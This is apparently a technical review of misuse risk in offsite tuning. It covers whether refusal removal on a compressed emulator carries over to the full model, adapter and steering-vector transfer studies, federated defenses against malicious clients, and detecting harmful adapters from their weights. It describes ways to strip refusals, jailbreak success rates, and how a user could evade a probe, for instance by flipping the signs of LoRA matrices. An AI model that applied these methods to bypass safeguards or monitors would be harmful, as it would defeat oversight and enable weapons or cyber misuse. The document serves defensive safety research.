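Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards hardly changed these scores. If both models complied with 95% of dangerous requests, their effective capabilities (accuracy multiplied by compliance rate) would be 0.52 and 0.81.

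The formula exaggerates the danger of small models. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still score about 0.25. Picking the right option is also much easier than writing instructions that work. The trend with size is still informative. With safeguards in place, effective capability stayed below 0.05 for most models, regardless of size. A provider that tested only the unmodified emulator would therefore see similarly low scores for a harmless emulator and a dangerous one.

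Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided most of this loss with their other method, which deletes the refusal direction from the weights without training. Someone who has the emulator can make that edit in every layer they have.

Defenses meant to make released models resist harmful training have generally failed when attackers adapt, even if they only train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six such defenses in *A Few Steps Further* and found that the model was more harmful than at release in all 72 runs.

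None of these experiments used an emulator, and a badly damaged one might behave differently. For example, fine-tuning could degrade it so much that its answers become useless. But dropping layers seems unlikely to make refusals harder to remove, and a provider should assume that the emulator's refusals offer almost no protection against a determined user.

### How much risk a release adds

An emulator without refusals adds little risk if anyone can already download a better model. OpenAI applied this reasoning in 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that testing whether the released version refuses would not have measured the risk of release, because attackers can change the model. OpenAI therefore took the role of an attacker with expert staff, good training data and millions of dollars' worth of computing,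 but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

The company first trained away the refusals. It then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and data from specialists, and another in hacking, on security puzzles. Finally, it compared both with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level, and compared the biology version with three open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. (In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.)

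The biology version of gpt-oss was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the rest. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Training for hacking barely helped, partly because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available, and this contributed to its decision to release it. The scores are now out of date, but the method is still useful.

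OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models but did not give the rivals the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated the risk gpt-oss would add. Such comparisons can also understate risk. If every developer shows only that its release is slightly more capable than the last one, the small increases could still add up to a dangerous level. OpenAI acknowledges this and recommends considering absolute risk as well.

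An emulator of the best closed model adds to what attackers can already do only if it is still more capable than the best open models after compression. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put open models about three months behind, based on benchmark scores for the best open model and the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Compression would therefore have to set the emulator back by less than about three months of general progress, or six to seven months in cybersecurity.

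An attacker would have had no reason to use the original emulator for OPT-6.7B, because a smaller model that was free to download scored higher on PIQA. The emulator had more than four billion weights and scored 59.4% after tuning. The full OPT-1.3B, less than a third of its size, scored 71.6% without any tuning.

Newer emulators compare better with open models because, after tuning, they perform nearly as well as the provider's untuned full model. But an attacker can also tune an open model, and if that model was as good as the provider's full model before tuning, it would probably outperform the tuned emulator. Releasing an emulator therefore adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse when the provider's model is no better than the open ones.

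The risk is more serious for a faithful emulator of a leading closed model, particularly in cybersecurity, where the gap is wider. It may also be serious for specialized models. For example, if a company trained a model on its own unpublished biology data, there might be no comparable open model, and a general gap of three months couldn't be used to judge the risk in that case.

A provider could measure this directly by fine-tuning its own emulator for harmful uses and comparing it with open models fine-tuned the same way. Nobody seems to have published such a test. It should cost much less than OpenAI's, since the emulator is smaller than the original model.

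### Emulators that lack the dangerous ability

If a user can train refusals away, a safer emulator would be one that lacks the ability to give useful harmful answers. The slow recovery of mathematical ability in the small models suggests that compression removes some of this ability as a side effect. However, the scores in that experiment were still rising when training stopped, so an attacker who trained for longer would have recovered more.

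Reducing the amount of dangerous material in the pretraining data is another option, but a partial reduction may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. After OpenAI trained both models not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology tests.

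A third approach is to delete the weights that produce harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed. They then gave each weight W a score based on the model's error L on those answers:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting a weight to zero changes the error by roughly −I, where the score I is the weight times its gradient. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.02, the score is −0.01, so deleting the weight raises the error on harmful answers by about 0.01. The weight was therefore helping to produce those answers. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

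Removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, sharply reduced harmful answers in three models, even under attacks that prevented them from refusing. Under these attacks, the pruned models often produced incoherent text. Removing the weights behind one type of harm, such as writing malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. They kept most ordinary skills but became somewhat worse at following instructions.

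The precision of the pruning matters a great deal. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), which also studies deleting weights to make models safer, reports that removing 3% of the weights in a single pass cut a model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70. Removing them in several rounds gave a much better balance between safety and usefulness.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability that Orgad and colleagues had removed by pruning. The knowledge was still there, and pruning had damaged only the model's means of expressing it. Recovery was incomplete, and some of the retrained models produced answers that looked like harmful instructions but contained little of use. Orgad and colleagues say their results are not yet a deployable defense. Pruning an emulator this way might delay an attacker, but the attacker could retrain it for as long as they liked.

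The order of the steps may matter as well. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* cites a finding that quantizing models restored up to 83% of the sensitive information they had been trained to forget. It is unknown whether dropping layers can have a similar effect, so a provider that removed an ability from the full model would need to check for it again in the finished emulator.

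Orgad and colleagues found that their pruned models refused too often, including on some harmless questions about finance. Such refusals would annoy a commercial chatbot's customers but matter much less in an emulator, because honest users need only useful gradients from it and don't rely on its answers. A provider could therefore remove more from an emulator than from its main product, except in sensitive fields. For example, a hospital that wants to tune a model on notes about overdoses needs good gradients on that subject, and those might be among the first things that such pruning destroys.

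## Experiments on carrying a learned behavior from one model to another

Nobody seems to have tested whether an adapter that removes refusals from an emulator also removes them from the full model. Developers of offsite tuning have begun to worry about misuse, but of the emulator. Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLEOT*, warn that existing emulators keep substantial abilities. They propose holding the emulator's error a fixed margin c above the full model's:

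L_E(a) = L_F(a) + c

Adding a constant margin to the loss doesn't change its gradient, so the user would get exactly the right training signal from a model that predicts text much worse than the original. A margin of 2 would multiply perplexity by e², or about 7.4. A real emulator can only approximate this, but the closer it comes, the better it works for malicious training too, at least on data where the margin stays constant.

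The best available evidence comes from experiments that moved a behavior between other pairs of models. They suggest that removing refusals from one model often carries over, at least in part, to a closely related model.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with a chat model that has refusal training and public weights. The experimenters would build several emulators from it, from crude ones that keep 40% of the parameters to faithful ones that keep 90%. That range would cover realistic designs, since Yao and colleagues kept 60% to 70% in their GradOT emulators. The experimenters would also include a version with the middle uncompressed. With each version, they would train one adapter on harmful examples, one on an ordinary task, and one on harmless but alarming material such as notes on overdoses. They would then count refusals with each adapter in the emulator and again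 with it in the full model.

Training with the uncompressed middle matters because it separates two things that might protect the full model. Let R₀ be the full model's original refusal rate, R_direct its rate with a harmful adapter trained on the uncompressed middle, and R_plug its rate with a harmful adapter trained on an emulator. The share of the damage that carries over is

T = (R₀ − R_plug) / (R₀ − R_direct)

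If the three rates were 95%, 5% and 35%, T would be 60/90, or two-thirds. If R_direct stayed near 95%, the protection would come from the frozen middle layers, and a better emulator wouldn't help an attacker. If R_direct fell but R_plug did not, the protection would come from the mismatch between the emulator and the full model, and would probably shrink as emulators improved.

If the full model still refused with the adapter in place, testing the emulator with the same adapter would help explain why. If the emulator also refused, the adapter never learned the behavior, but if it complied, the behavior was lost in the transfer. The experimenters would also need to test a random change of the same size as the harmful adapter's, since any large enough disturbance may break refusals. When grading answers, they would need to separate harmful help from nonsense. With 500 prompts, the margin of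 error on a refusal rate would be at most about four percentage points.

### From a small model to a large one

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tested whether steering vectors found in one model work in another. A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a model's internal activations to push its behavior one way, for example toward writing in French or away from refusing. Their hypothesis is that a simple formula converts the activations of a small model into those of a larger relative:

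h_large ≈ A h_small + p

The matrix A and the fixed offset p are both learned by running the two models on the same general text. Bello and colleagues used Gemma 2 models with two billion and nine billion weights. They derived a refusal vector in one model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, converted it, and applied it in the other model at a range of strengths. The converted vector lowered refusals about as well as one found in the receiving model, and it worked in both directions.

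The evidence is weak, though. Each score is an average over only 15 responses, which gives a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points, so a transfer that lost a fifth of the effect could look complete. Bello and colleagues also chose layers where steering already worked in both models, which made failure less likely. They had GPT-4.1 grade whether each response was harmless, because it answered no every time they asked whether the model had refused. That choice is unlikely to exaggerate the result, since a grader would probably mark nonsense as harmless.

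A broader test supports the general idea. It used multiple-choice questions about many kinds of behavior to measure how strongly the nine-billion-weight model preferred one answer over the other. On most of the tasks, the model's preferences under converted vectors closely tracked its preferences under its own vectors. However, the paper mentions a separate group that got mixed or negative results from the same kind of conversion.

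Offsite tuning should be easier than transfer between the two Gemma models, which have different weights throughout, because it needs no conversion and the emulator consists largely of the full model's own weights. It is harder in another way, because the user in the original method can change only the layers at the model's two ends, while Bello and colleagues could intervene at whichever layer worked best.

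### Across model families

Whole adapters can also transfer refusal removal, but the results vary much more. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, trained small adapters on chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and applied them to other models. Their method converts the recipient's activations into corresponding donor activations, applies the donor's adapter to them, and converts the resulting change back. They tested the recipients on two standard sets of harmful requests and used a safety classifier to judge the answers.

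Before receiving a transferred adapter, most of the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of the requests. Afterward, many did so for between 20% and 80%. Adapters from Qwen2.5-7B transferred best, with average harmful-answer rates of 41% and 47% on the two request sets across other models, and more than 80% on both sets in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.2-1B was the most susceptible recipient, with averages of 62% and 55%. Transfer generally worked best between models of the same family.

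No transferred adapter had a meaningful effect on Gemma-2-2B. This may be weaker evidence of Gemma's resistance than it seems, because the experiment included no other Gemma model as a donor. Bello and colleagues weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B with a vector from a larger model in the same family. An emulator is much more closely related to its full model than any donor in either experiment was to its recipient, so the Gemma result is weak evidence that an emulator-trained adapter would fail on the full model.

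Wang and colleagues fitted the translation on 1,030 ordinary prompts, such as requests for help with an email, and it still worked on harmful requests. This weakens the hope that, in offsite tuning, an emulator matched to the full model on ordinary text would poorly predict the full model's behavior on harmful text. A badly compressed emulator might still match the full model on ordinary text but not on harmful text.

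The same method also strengthened refusals in a test on 2,000 disguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 36.9% of them without an adapter and to 20.4% with one trained on Llama-3.2-3B. An adapter trained directly on the larger model lowered the rate only to 28.6%, but an earlier checkpoint of it had reached 21.1%, so the transferred adapter probably matched direct training rather than beating it. In the other direction, an adapter from the larger model lowered the smaller model's rate from 31.3% to 16.4%, compared with 12.2% for the smaller model's own adapter.

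Transfer also had side effects. The smaller Llama originally refused 3.2% of 221 harmless prompts that resembled attacks, but refused 8.6% with its own adapter and 14.5% with the transferred one. In other tests, some recipients, particularly small ones, produced incoherent text. Wang and colleagues found that adapters for strengthening refusals or for step-by-step reasoning transferred less well between dissimilar models than adapters for suppressing refusals. A plausible reason is that useful refusals require a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, while complying with everything does not.

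*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) uses a different method and reports that refusal removal carried over in all eight pairs of models tested.

An offsite user avoids translation errors because the adapter's layers fit the full model exactly. The bottom layers also compute the same thing in the emulator and the full model, since they receive the same text. The mismatch begins in the middle layers. The emulator's middle layers are distilled using the outputs of the original bottom layers, but harmful training changes those outputs, and the emulator and the full model may handle the new ones differently. The top layers then receive different inputs in the full model from those they were trained on. Command-V has an advantage here because its adapters act at every other layer of the donor and so reach all depths of the recipient.

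### Ordinary adapters

LoRA updates for ordinary tasks transfer much less impressively. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, moved them among four small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models without using any data. Their method finds the strongest directions in the two models' weight matrices, lines them up, and keeps the part of the source update ΔW_s that lies along them:

ΔW_t = U Uᵀ ΔW_s V Vᵀ

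The columns of U and V, 320 in each, are the aligned directions, and ΔW_t is the update for the target model. Any part of the original update outside those directions is lost.

Xia and colleagues tested the four models on four sets of science and common-sense questions, for a total of 16 comparisons. Directly trained adapters raised accuracy by an average of 0.84 percentage points, and transferred ones by 0.48. Two results on the same set of school science questions account for nearly four-fifths of the transferred gain: 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.3 for Llama. Five of the 16 transfers left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. On an easier set of science questions, Xia and colleagues also tried resizing an update to fit Llama without any alignment. Accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 83.3% for their own method and 82.6% for the unmodified model.

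Xia and colleagues conclude that updates transfer better between similar architectures, but their figures support this only weakly. The largest gain they discuss for a specific pair of models, 2.6% relative to the untuned model, came from moving an update from Gemma to Llama, which differ in how their attention works. Moving an update to Llama from Qwen2.5-3B, which has a more similar design, made Llama slightly worse.

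These results are a poor guide to refusal removal, mainly because the models could already answer most of the questions, so the adapters had little effect to begin with. Wang and colleagues noticed the same problem in Command-V, where adapters that barely improved the donor had almost no effect on the recipient. Harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, can take a model from refusing nearly everything to refusing almost nothing, so a large effect would remain even if half of it were lost in the transfer. Offsite tuning is also a much easier case, because no part of the update has to be discarded to make it fit.

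LoRAM, which trains updates on a pruned model, is closer in structure to offsite tuning because its updates also fit the full model. Zhang and colleagues expect the best update for the pruned model to approximate the best one for the original only if the two models still encode much the same knowledge. When they didn't retrain the pruned model first, they found gains hard to maintain once pruning removed about 65% or more of the weights. The original OPT emulators drop 36% to 60% of the middle layers. Dropping layers differs from pruning within them, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary emulators don't remove so much of the model that transfer should fail.

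### Adapters that fit without translation

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) reports the most relevant measurements of safety behavior. Lowet and Kurzeja trained LoRA updates on base models, which have had only pretraining, and added the updates unchanged to the finished chat versions. As in offsite tuning, each update had the right dimensions for the receiving model, but that model's weights differed from the ones the update was trained with.

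The training data were about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that Claude Opus 5 wrote to illustrate Anthropic's published constitution, a statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. The data contained no harmful requests. For comparison, Lowet and Kurzeja trained further updates on similar documents with no ethical content, about careful work in areas like gardening and home repair. They then used six methods to attack the chat version of Qwen3.5-4B with up to 259 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that drew a specific and convincing harmful answer, averaged over three training runs for each kind of update.

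| Attack | No adapter | Constitution adapter | Careful-work adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request put in the past tense | 35% | 5% | 14% |
| Request placed in a coding task | 25% | 2% | 34% |
| Request reworded and nested in another task | 24% | 2% | 46% |
| Fixed jailbreak templates | 56% | 3% | 96% |
| Up to 75 random variations | 76% | 26% | 91% |
| Prompts that another model keeps refining | 44% | 19% | 99% |

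The constitution adapters improved the model's resistance to every attack, though they had never been trained on the chat version. Updates trained directly on the chat version did about as well as the adapters against the simpler attacks and better against attacks spread over a long conversation. Effects on Llama and Gemma models were somewhat smaller and more variable.

The careful-work column is more worrying for offsite tuning because it shows accidental harm carrying over from one model to another. Harmless training on a base model made the chat model far easier to attack in five of the six tests. In the earlier experiments on *Safety Offset Learning*, training on ordinary instructions hardly affected refusals, but those tests used plain harmful requests, and a model may keep refusing these while losing its resistance to disguised ones. Lowet and Kurzeja also trained heavily, with up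 to 16 passes over about 45 million tokens.

These adapters seem to have weakened the model's defenses by disturbing the model, rather than by learning to oppose refusals. When Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted a careful-work adapter from the model instead of adding it, the defenses also weakened. In a related set of adapters that act on activations, the learned directions were nearly at right angles to the refusal direction.

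These results bear on two reasons to think an emulator-trained adapter might fail. The first is that compression may erase the emulator's refusals, but adapters trained on base models, which haven't had refusal training, still had large effects on the chat models. The second is the gradient-similarity condition, which applies to effects that training aims for but not to damage that comes from disturbance alone.

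Carrying a learned behavior from a base model to its chat version is still easier than offsite tuning in two respects. Both versions have all their layers, while an emulator may lack a third or more of them. The LoRA updates for Qwen were also in eight layers spread evenly through the model's 32, so they could act on the middle layers directly. Newer offsite tuning designs such as ScaleOT come closer to this placement than the original method does.

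### Why safer models are also evidence of danger

Several of these results concern adapters that made models safer, but they also indicate whether harmful adapters would transfer. Whether an adapter keeps its effect in a second model depends on how similarly the two models respond to its parameters, whether or not the effect is wanted. For steering vectors, this symmetry between wanted and unwanted effects is almost exact. If a matrix A converts a direction v correctly, it also converts the opposite direction, because A(−v) = −Av. A conversion that preserves a shift toward refusing therefore also preserves a shift away from it.

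Whole models aren't linear, so this symmetry breaks down for large changes, and the evidence suggests that this favors the attacker. Adding and subtracting the careful-work adapters both weakened the chat model, and Command-V worked on a wider range of models when suppressing refusals than when strengthening them. There seem to be more ways to damage refusals than to improve them. If a safety-improving adapter still works after being moved from one model to another, a harmful one probably would too, but if it fails, that would be little evidence that a harmful one would also fail.

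A provider could check an emulator without making a harmful adapter. It would train an adapter on the emulator to strengthen refusals, install that adapter in the full model, and measure how much of the improvement remained. If most of the improvement remained, the provider should expect harmful training on that emulator to carry over to the full model as well.

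## Experiments on servers that receive adapters but never see the training data

If harmful training on an emulator carries over to the full model, the provider has to recognize a harmful adapter or repair the damage without seeing the user's data. Researchers have studied much the same problem in federated instruction tuning, where many clients train one shared model while keeping their data private.

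Training runs in rounds. In the usual setup, which *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes, the server sends the current LoRA weights to the clients, they train them on their own data and send them back, and the server averages the results. If client i holds a share pᵢ of the training examples and changes the weights by Δᵢ, the shared weights θ become

θ + Σ pᵢ Δᵢ

Like an offsite provider, the server receives weights but not the training data. But the clients train on the real model instead of an emulator, so their updates don't have to work on a different model from the one they were trained on. The server also averages each harmful update with updates from honest clients, whereas an offsite provider installs one user's adapter without averaging it with others.

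### What a few malicious clients can do

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) gave seven of ten clients ordinary chatbot conversations and the other three harmful requests with helpful answers. Three randomly chosen clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The researchers then sent the finished model harmful requests and measured the share of safe answers, both by matching set phrases and with a classifier called MD-Judge.

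In the worst case, malicious clients reduced the share of responses that MD-Judge rated safe from 66% to 11%. This fall of 55 percentage points is the largest in the main results, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 70%. The phrase-matching score also fell, from 83% to 43%. The model's score for helpfulness on ordinary questions was 4.19 with and without malicious clients, so a routine quality test would not have revealed the attack.

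The starting model was the base version of Llama 2, which has no refusal training. Any refusals had to come from the honest clients' conversations, so the attack mostly stopped the model from learning to refuse. Removing refusals that a provider has already trained into a model is a somewhat different task, though the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests it isn't much harder.

Ye and colleagues tried six older defenses that compare the clients' updates. Krum, for example, keeps the updates closest to the others, and another takes the median of each weight so that a few extreme updates have little influence. According to the abstract, these defenses improved safety by at most 4 points. The detailed results show slightly larger gains, of up to 5 points on MD-Judge and, in one case, 15 on phrase matching, but none of the defenses came close to undoing the damage.

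Further training after the merge worked much better. The server fine-tuned the averaged LoRA weights on 1,000 examples that paired harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary questions with helpful answers. When another language model wrote the examples, the MD-Judge score rose from 12% to 82% in one test and from 11% to 83% in another. Examples from an existing public dataset helped far less, with final scores between 13% and 44%.

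An offsite provider could apply the same repair to every adapter it receives, without deciding which ones are harmful. Users couldn't undo the repair by retraining, because they never get the repaired weights back. The main drawback would be for honest users, though a customized skill can survive the repair. In a test where half of each honest client's data was programming examples, the repaired model solved 17.7% of coding problems, compared with 17.1% for a model trained without malicious clients. However, Ye and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired models refused harmless requests.

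### Why harmful updates can look ordinary

Ye and colleagues think the older defenses failed because honest and malicious clients teach the model nearly the same thing, which is to answer directly and in detail. The conference version of the paper (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compares a client that trains on instructions for making a sandwich with one that trains on instructions for making a bomb. Both push the model toward responses like "Certainly! First, you...". In older attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, a malicious client might label cats as dogs, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from the honest clients.

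They also measured how similar the updates were among ten clients with five different datasets, two of them harmful. The harmful updates didn't form a visible group, and Krum gave no weight to two honest clients.

Comparing clients' changes seems to work better when the attackers' training has a more distinctive effect. In *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), malicious clients trained on wrong next words, an attack much closer to mislabeling cats. The server compares only the changes in each client's normalization layers, which rescale a model's internal signals, with the latest changes from all the clients it has seen. With 40% of 200 clients malicious, this defense gave better perplexity than six others. It requires an honest majority, and the paper excludes attackers who deliberately imitate honest changes.

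In *IndexGuard*, Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026) detect backdoors by checking whether clients' largest weight changes occur in the same places. For their main tests, they assume that the attackers share a trigger, because a common goal makes malicious updates resemble one another. With a lone offsite attacker, there would be no group of similar malicious updates to detect.

### A probe that learns from labeled updates

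*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about harmful updates. It used the same datasets as Ye and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The attack was again effective. Llama's phrase-matching score fell from 90.77 to 60.77 when 20% of clients were malicious, and to 45.77 when 50% were.

Their defense is a small classifier, or probe, which they train before the federated process begins. They simulate honest and malicious clients and record how each changes the LoRA matrix B in the model's first layer. They string these changes into one long list of numbers, scale it to length 1 to get x, and fit a logistic regression:

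s = σ(aᵀx + c)

Here, a is a list of learned weights, c is a constant, and s is the estimated probability that the update is malicious. The server uses s to reduce the influence of suspicious clients on the average.

There are three versions. The client-level version scores only the finished update. The step-level version scores the update after each of the client's ten training steps and keeps a running count of suspicious ones. In the shadow-level version, each client also trains a separate LoRA copy only for detection. If the probe flags a fraction ρ of the copy's steps, the client's weight becomes (1 − ρ)⁷, so three flagged steps out of ten cut it to about 8%.

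The table gives phrase-matching scores with 30% of clients malicious, BeaverTails as the harmful data and LMSYS-Chat as the honest data.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | What the server needs besides the final update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no malicious clients | 90.77 | 97.69 | Nothing |
| Plain averaging | 51.73 | 60.77 | Nothing |
| Best older defense tested | 60.19 (Krum) | 80.58 (DnC) | Other clients' updates |
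| Client-level probe | 84.42 | 69.04 | Labeled examples |
| Step-level probe | 88.85 | 70.38 | Labeled examples and every intermediate update |
| Shadow-level probe | 91.92 | 97.88 | Labeled examples and a second training run by the client |

The older defenses and the probe use different information, which is why the results for Llama seem to conflict with the claim that harmful updates are hard to distinguish. The older defenses look for an update that is unlike the rest, while the probe was trained on labeled examples to detect specific differences.

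Suppose an update had only three numbers. An honest client sends (10, 4, 1), another honest client with a different subject sends (10, −4, 1), and a malicious client sends (10, 4, −1). The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, is 0.98 between the malicious update and the first honest one, and 0.73 between the two honest ones. A defense that compares updates would reject the second honest client. A probe trained on labeled updates could learn that only the sign of the third number matters, and would then classify all three correctly.

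The small number of clients also makes it harder to compare them in these experiments. When three of ten clients are malicious and the server picks three per round, malicious clients are the majority of those picked in about 18% of rounds. However, Ye and colleagues got similar results with 50 and 100 clients, so the small number of clients can't be the whole explanation.

Comparing updates with each other can sometimes reveal the harmful ones. On Qwen, DnC, which looks for the main directions in which updates differ, recovered about 20 points and beat the client-level probe. This happened in only one of the four dataset combinations, but it shows that the best defense can depend on the model.

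### Harmful data unlike the training set

Tao and colleagues trained the probe on examples that were not in the federated tests but came from the same datasets. The probe might therefore have learned to recognize the subjects and style of BeaverTails instead of harmful training in general.

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Safe-FCL*. They sorted data from 34 sources into five kinds of harm, trained the probes on four of them in sequence, and then tested the probes on the fifth, which covered discrimination and interpersonal harm. The client-level probe classified 91.67% of the updates in this test correctly, or 88.33% when it had been trained on the first four kinds in a different order. The honest data included harmful requests with safe answers, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting dangerous subjects.

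These figures suggest that the probe learns something about harmful training that isn't specific to one dataset. But they are less impressive than they look, because 70% of the data was honest. If the detection test had the same split, a detector that called every update honest would be right 70% of the time. The harmful examples were also openly harmful. No one seems to have tested the probe on an adapter trained with the ten obedience examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, or with harmless questions that a model is inclined to refuse.

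Accurate detection didn't always protect the shared model. After the third kind of harm, the client-level probe classified 91% of test updates correctly, yet the model's average phrase-matching score was only 50.27, compared with 45.53 for plain averaging. This may be partly because this version never excludes a client completely. Even a client with a score of 1 keeps 13% of its normal weight. Tao and colleagues also found that the probe became less precise as training changed the shared model, so they stopped updating the clients' weights after 20 rounds.

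Ma and colleagues' own detector did better, classifying about 96% of the unseen updates correctly. The detector limits how much new training can overwrite what it learned about earlier kinds of harm. They did not test it against attackers who try to evade detection.

### Which versions an offsite provider could use

Only the client-level probe fits offsite tuning as it stands. The step-level version needs the intermediate updates, which the user would have to send and could fabricate. The shadow-level version, which performed best, relies on the suspected client to train the extra copy honestly. A malicious user could train that copy on harmless data and the real adapter on harmful data. Safe-FCL has the same weakness because it also judges clients by a separate training run on their own data.

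To build a client-level probe, a provider could train many adapters on its own emulator, some on harmless and some on harmful data. The best way to label each adapter would be to test it in the full model, since an adapter that removes the emulator's refusals may not remove the full model's. Tao and colleagues found that probes transfer poorly between models, so the provider would probably need a new probe for each model and emulator.

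Offsite tuning would avoid the drift that made the probe less precise, because every user starts from the same adapter and sends back only one update. But the probe's training examples used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the federated clients, and an offsite user can choose these settings. The provider would need to train the probe on examples that cover a wide range of them.

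In Tao and colleagues' tests on Llama, the client-level probe caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 17% of honest ones. Judging from the percentages, each test included only about 60 updates, all from the same ten clients, so these rates are rough estimates. At a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, a provider that received 1,000 adapters, 10 of them malicious, would flag those 10 and about 74 honest ones. That is too many false alarms to reject flagged adapters automatically, but the probe could help the provider decide which adapters to test most thoroughly.

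A user who knows about the probe could probably evade it. One way would be to leave the first layer alone and make the harmful changes elsewhere. The provider could respond by reading every layer of the adapter, but the LoRA format offers another way around the probe. A LoRA update is the product BA, and

BA = (−B)(−A)

so a user can reverse the sign of every number in both matrices without changing what the adapter does. The probe reads only B. In offsite tuning B starts at zero, so reversing its sign turns x into −x. If c is close to zero, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.05.

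The provider could prevent this by having users train only B and checking that A came back unchanged. The probe also requires all clients to start from the same random A, and fixing A would meet that requirement too. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ, so the same data produces a different B when A differs. Alternatively, the provider could train a probe on the product BA, which such rewriting cannot change. Safe-FCL already uses this product in another part of its defense. Detectors designed for single adapters face similar attempts at evasion.

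*FedDetox* (2026) deals with honest clients who don't know that their data contains toxic material, and proposes cleaning it on their own devices. A provider could include such a filter with the emulator. This would reduce accidental harm without exposing private data, but a malicious user would turn it off.

### One adapter at full strength

Averaging clients' updates limits what a malicious client can do. Suppose a harmful update moves the model 3 units away from refusing and two honest updates each move it 1 unit toward refusing. Their average moves it only a third of a unit away from refusing, compared with 3 units if the server installed the harmful update alone.

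Dogani and colleagues measured this kind of dilution with backdoors. When three malicious clients out of ten used the same trigger, the backdoor worked almost 99% of the time by the ninth round. When each used a different kind of trigger, the average success rate was 33% after ten rounds. An offsite attacker doesn't need allies to avoid this dilution and can train as long as they like. The federated results therefore probably understate the damage that one harmful adapter could do, except where the emulator is a poor match for the full model.

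A provider also can't copy the federated rule for weighting updates. With weight w and n training examples, a single client's contribution is

(n w / n w) Δ = Δ

so the weight cancels out and the update goes in at full strength, however suspicious it is. Tao and colleagues' server does skip a round if the average weight falls below 0.2, but under their client-level formula a malicious-probability score of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.25. With only one client, the server would install that update unchanged. An offsite provider would have to set its own threshold for rejecting an adapter, and each false alarm would cost an honest customer the whole service instead of a little influence on a shared model.

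An offsite provider has one advantage over a federated server, because it always has the individual adapter and can examine it for as long as it needs before any customer uses the plug-in model. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the clients' combined update.

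## Tests of detecting harmful adapters from their weights

Weight inspection, which analyzes a submitted adapter's numbers without running a model, takes the least compute of any way to examine it. It requires no test prompts and no guess about what might trigger bad behavior. Published detectors have often scored perfectly on adapters that resembled their training examples but failed on adapters from other sources. Most of them look for backdoors, so there is much less evidence on detecting adapters that simply remove refusals.

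### Turning an adapter into a few numbers

The provider first isolates what the user changed. For a LoRA adapter, it multiplies B and A to get the update ΔW. For whole layers, it subtracts the original weights from the returned ones. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), a method that analyzed weight differences found the backdoors in all five models of one test set. When the same method analyzed the finished weights instead, it still worked perfectly on two of the models but did no better than chance on another.

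Suppose the provider sent out a matrix with rows (10, 2) and (1, 7), and the user returned one with rows (13, 2) and (5, 12). The update ΔW has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its overall size, or Frobenius norm, is

√(3² + 0² + 4² + 5²) = √50 ≈ 7.07

Singular value decomposition splits the update into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

Each piece responds to inputs along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. The singular value σ is the piece's strength. In this example, the input (1, 1) produces (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, and the input (1, −1) produces (3, −1), which is 2.24 times as long. These are the two main input directions, so σ₁ is 6.71 and σ₂ is 2.24. The main output direction, u₁, is (1, 3) scaled to length 1.

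Detectors often summarize the singular values by how much the largest one dominates:

concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂) = 0.75

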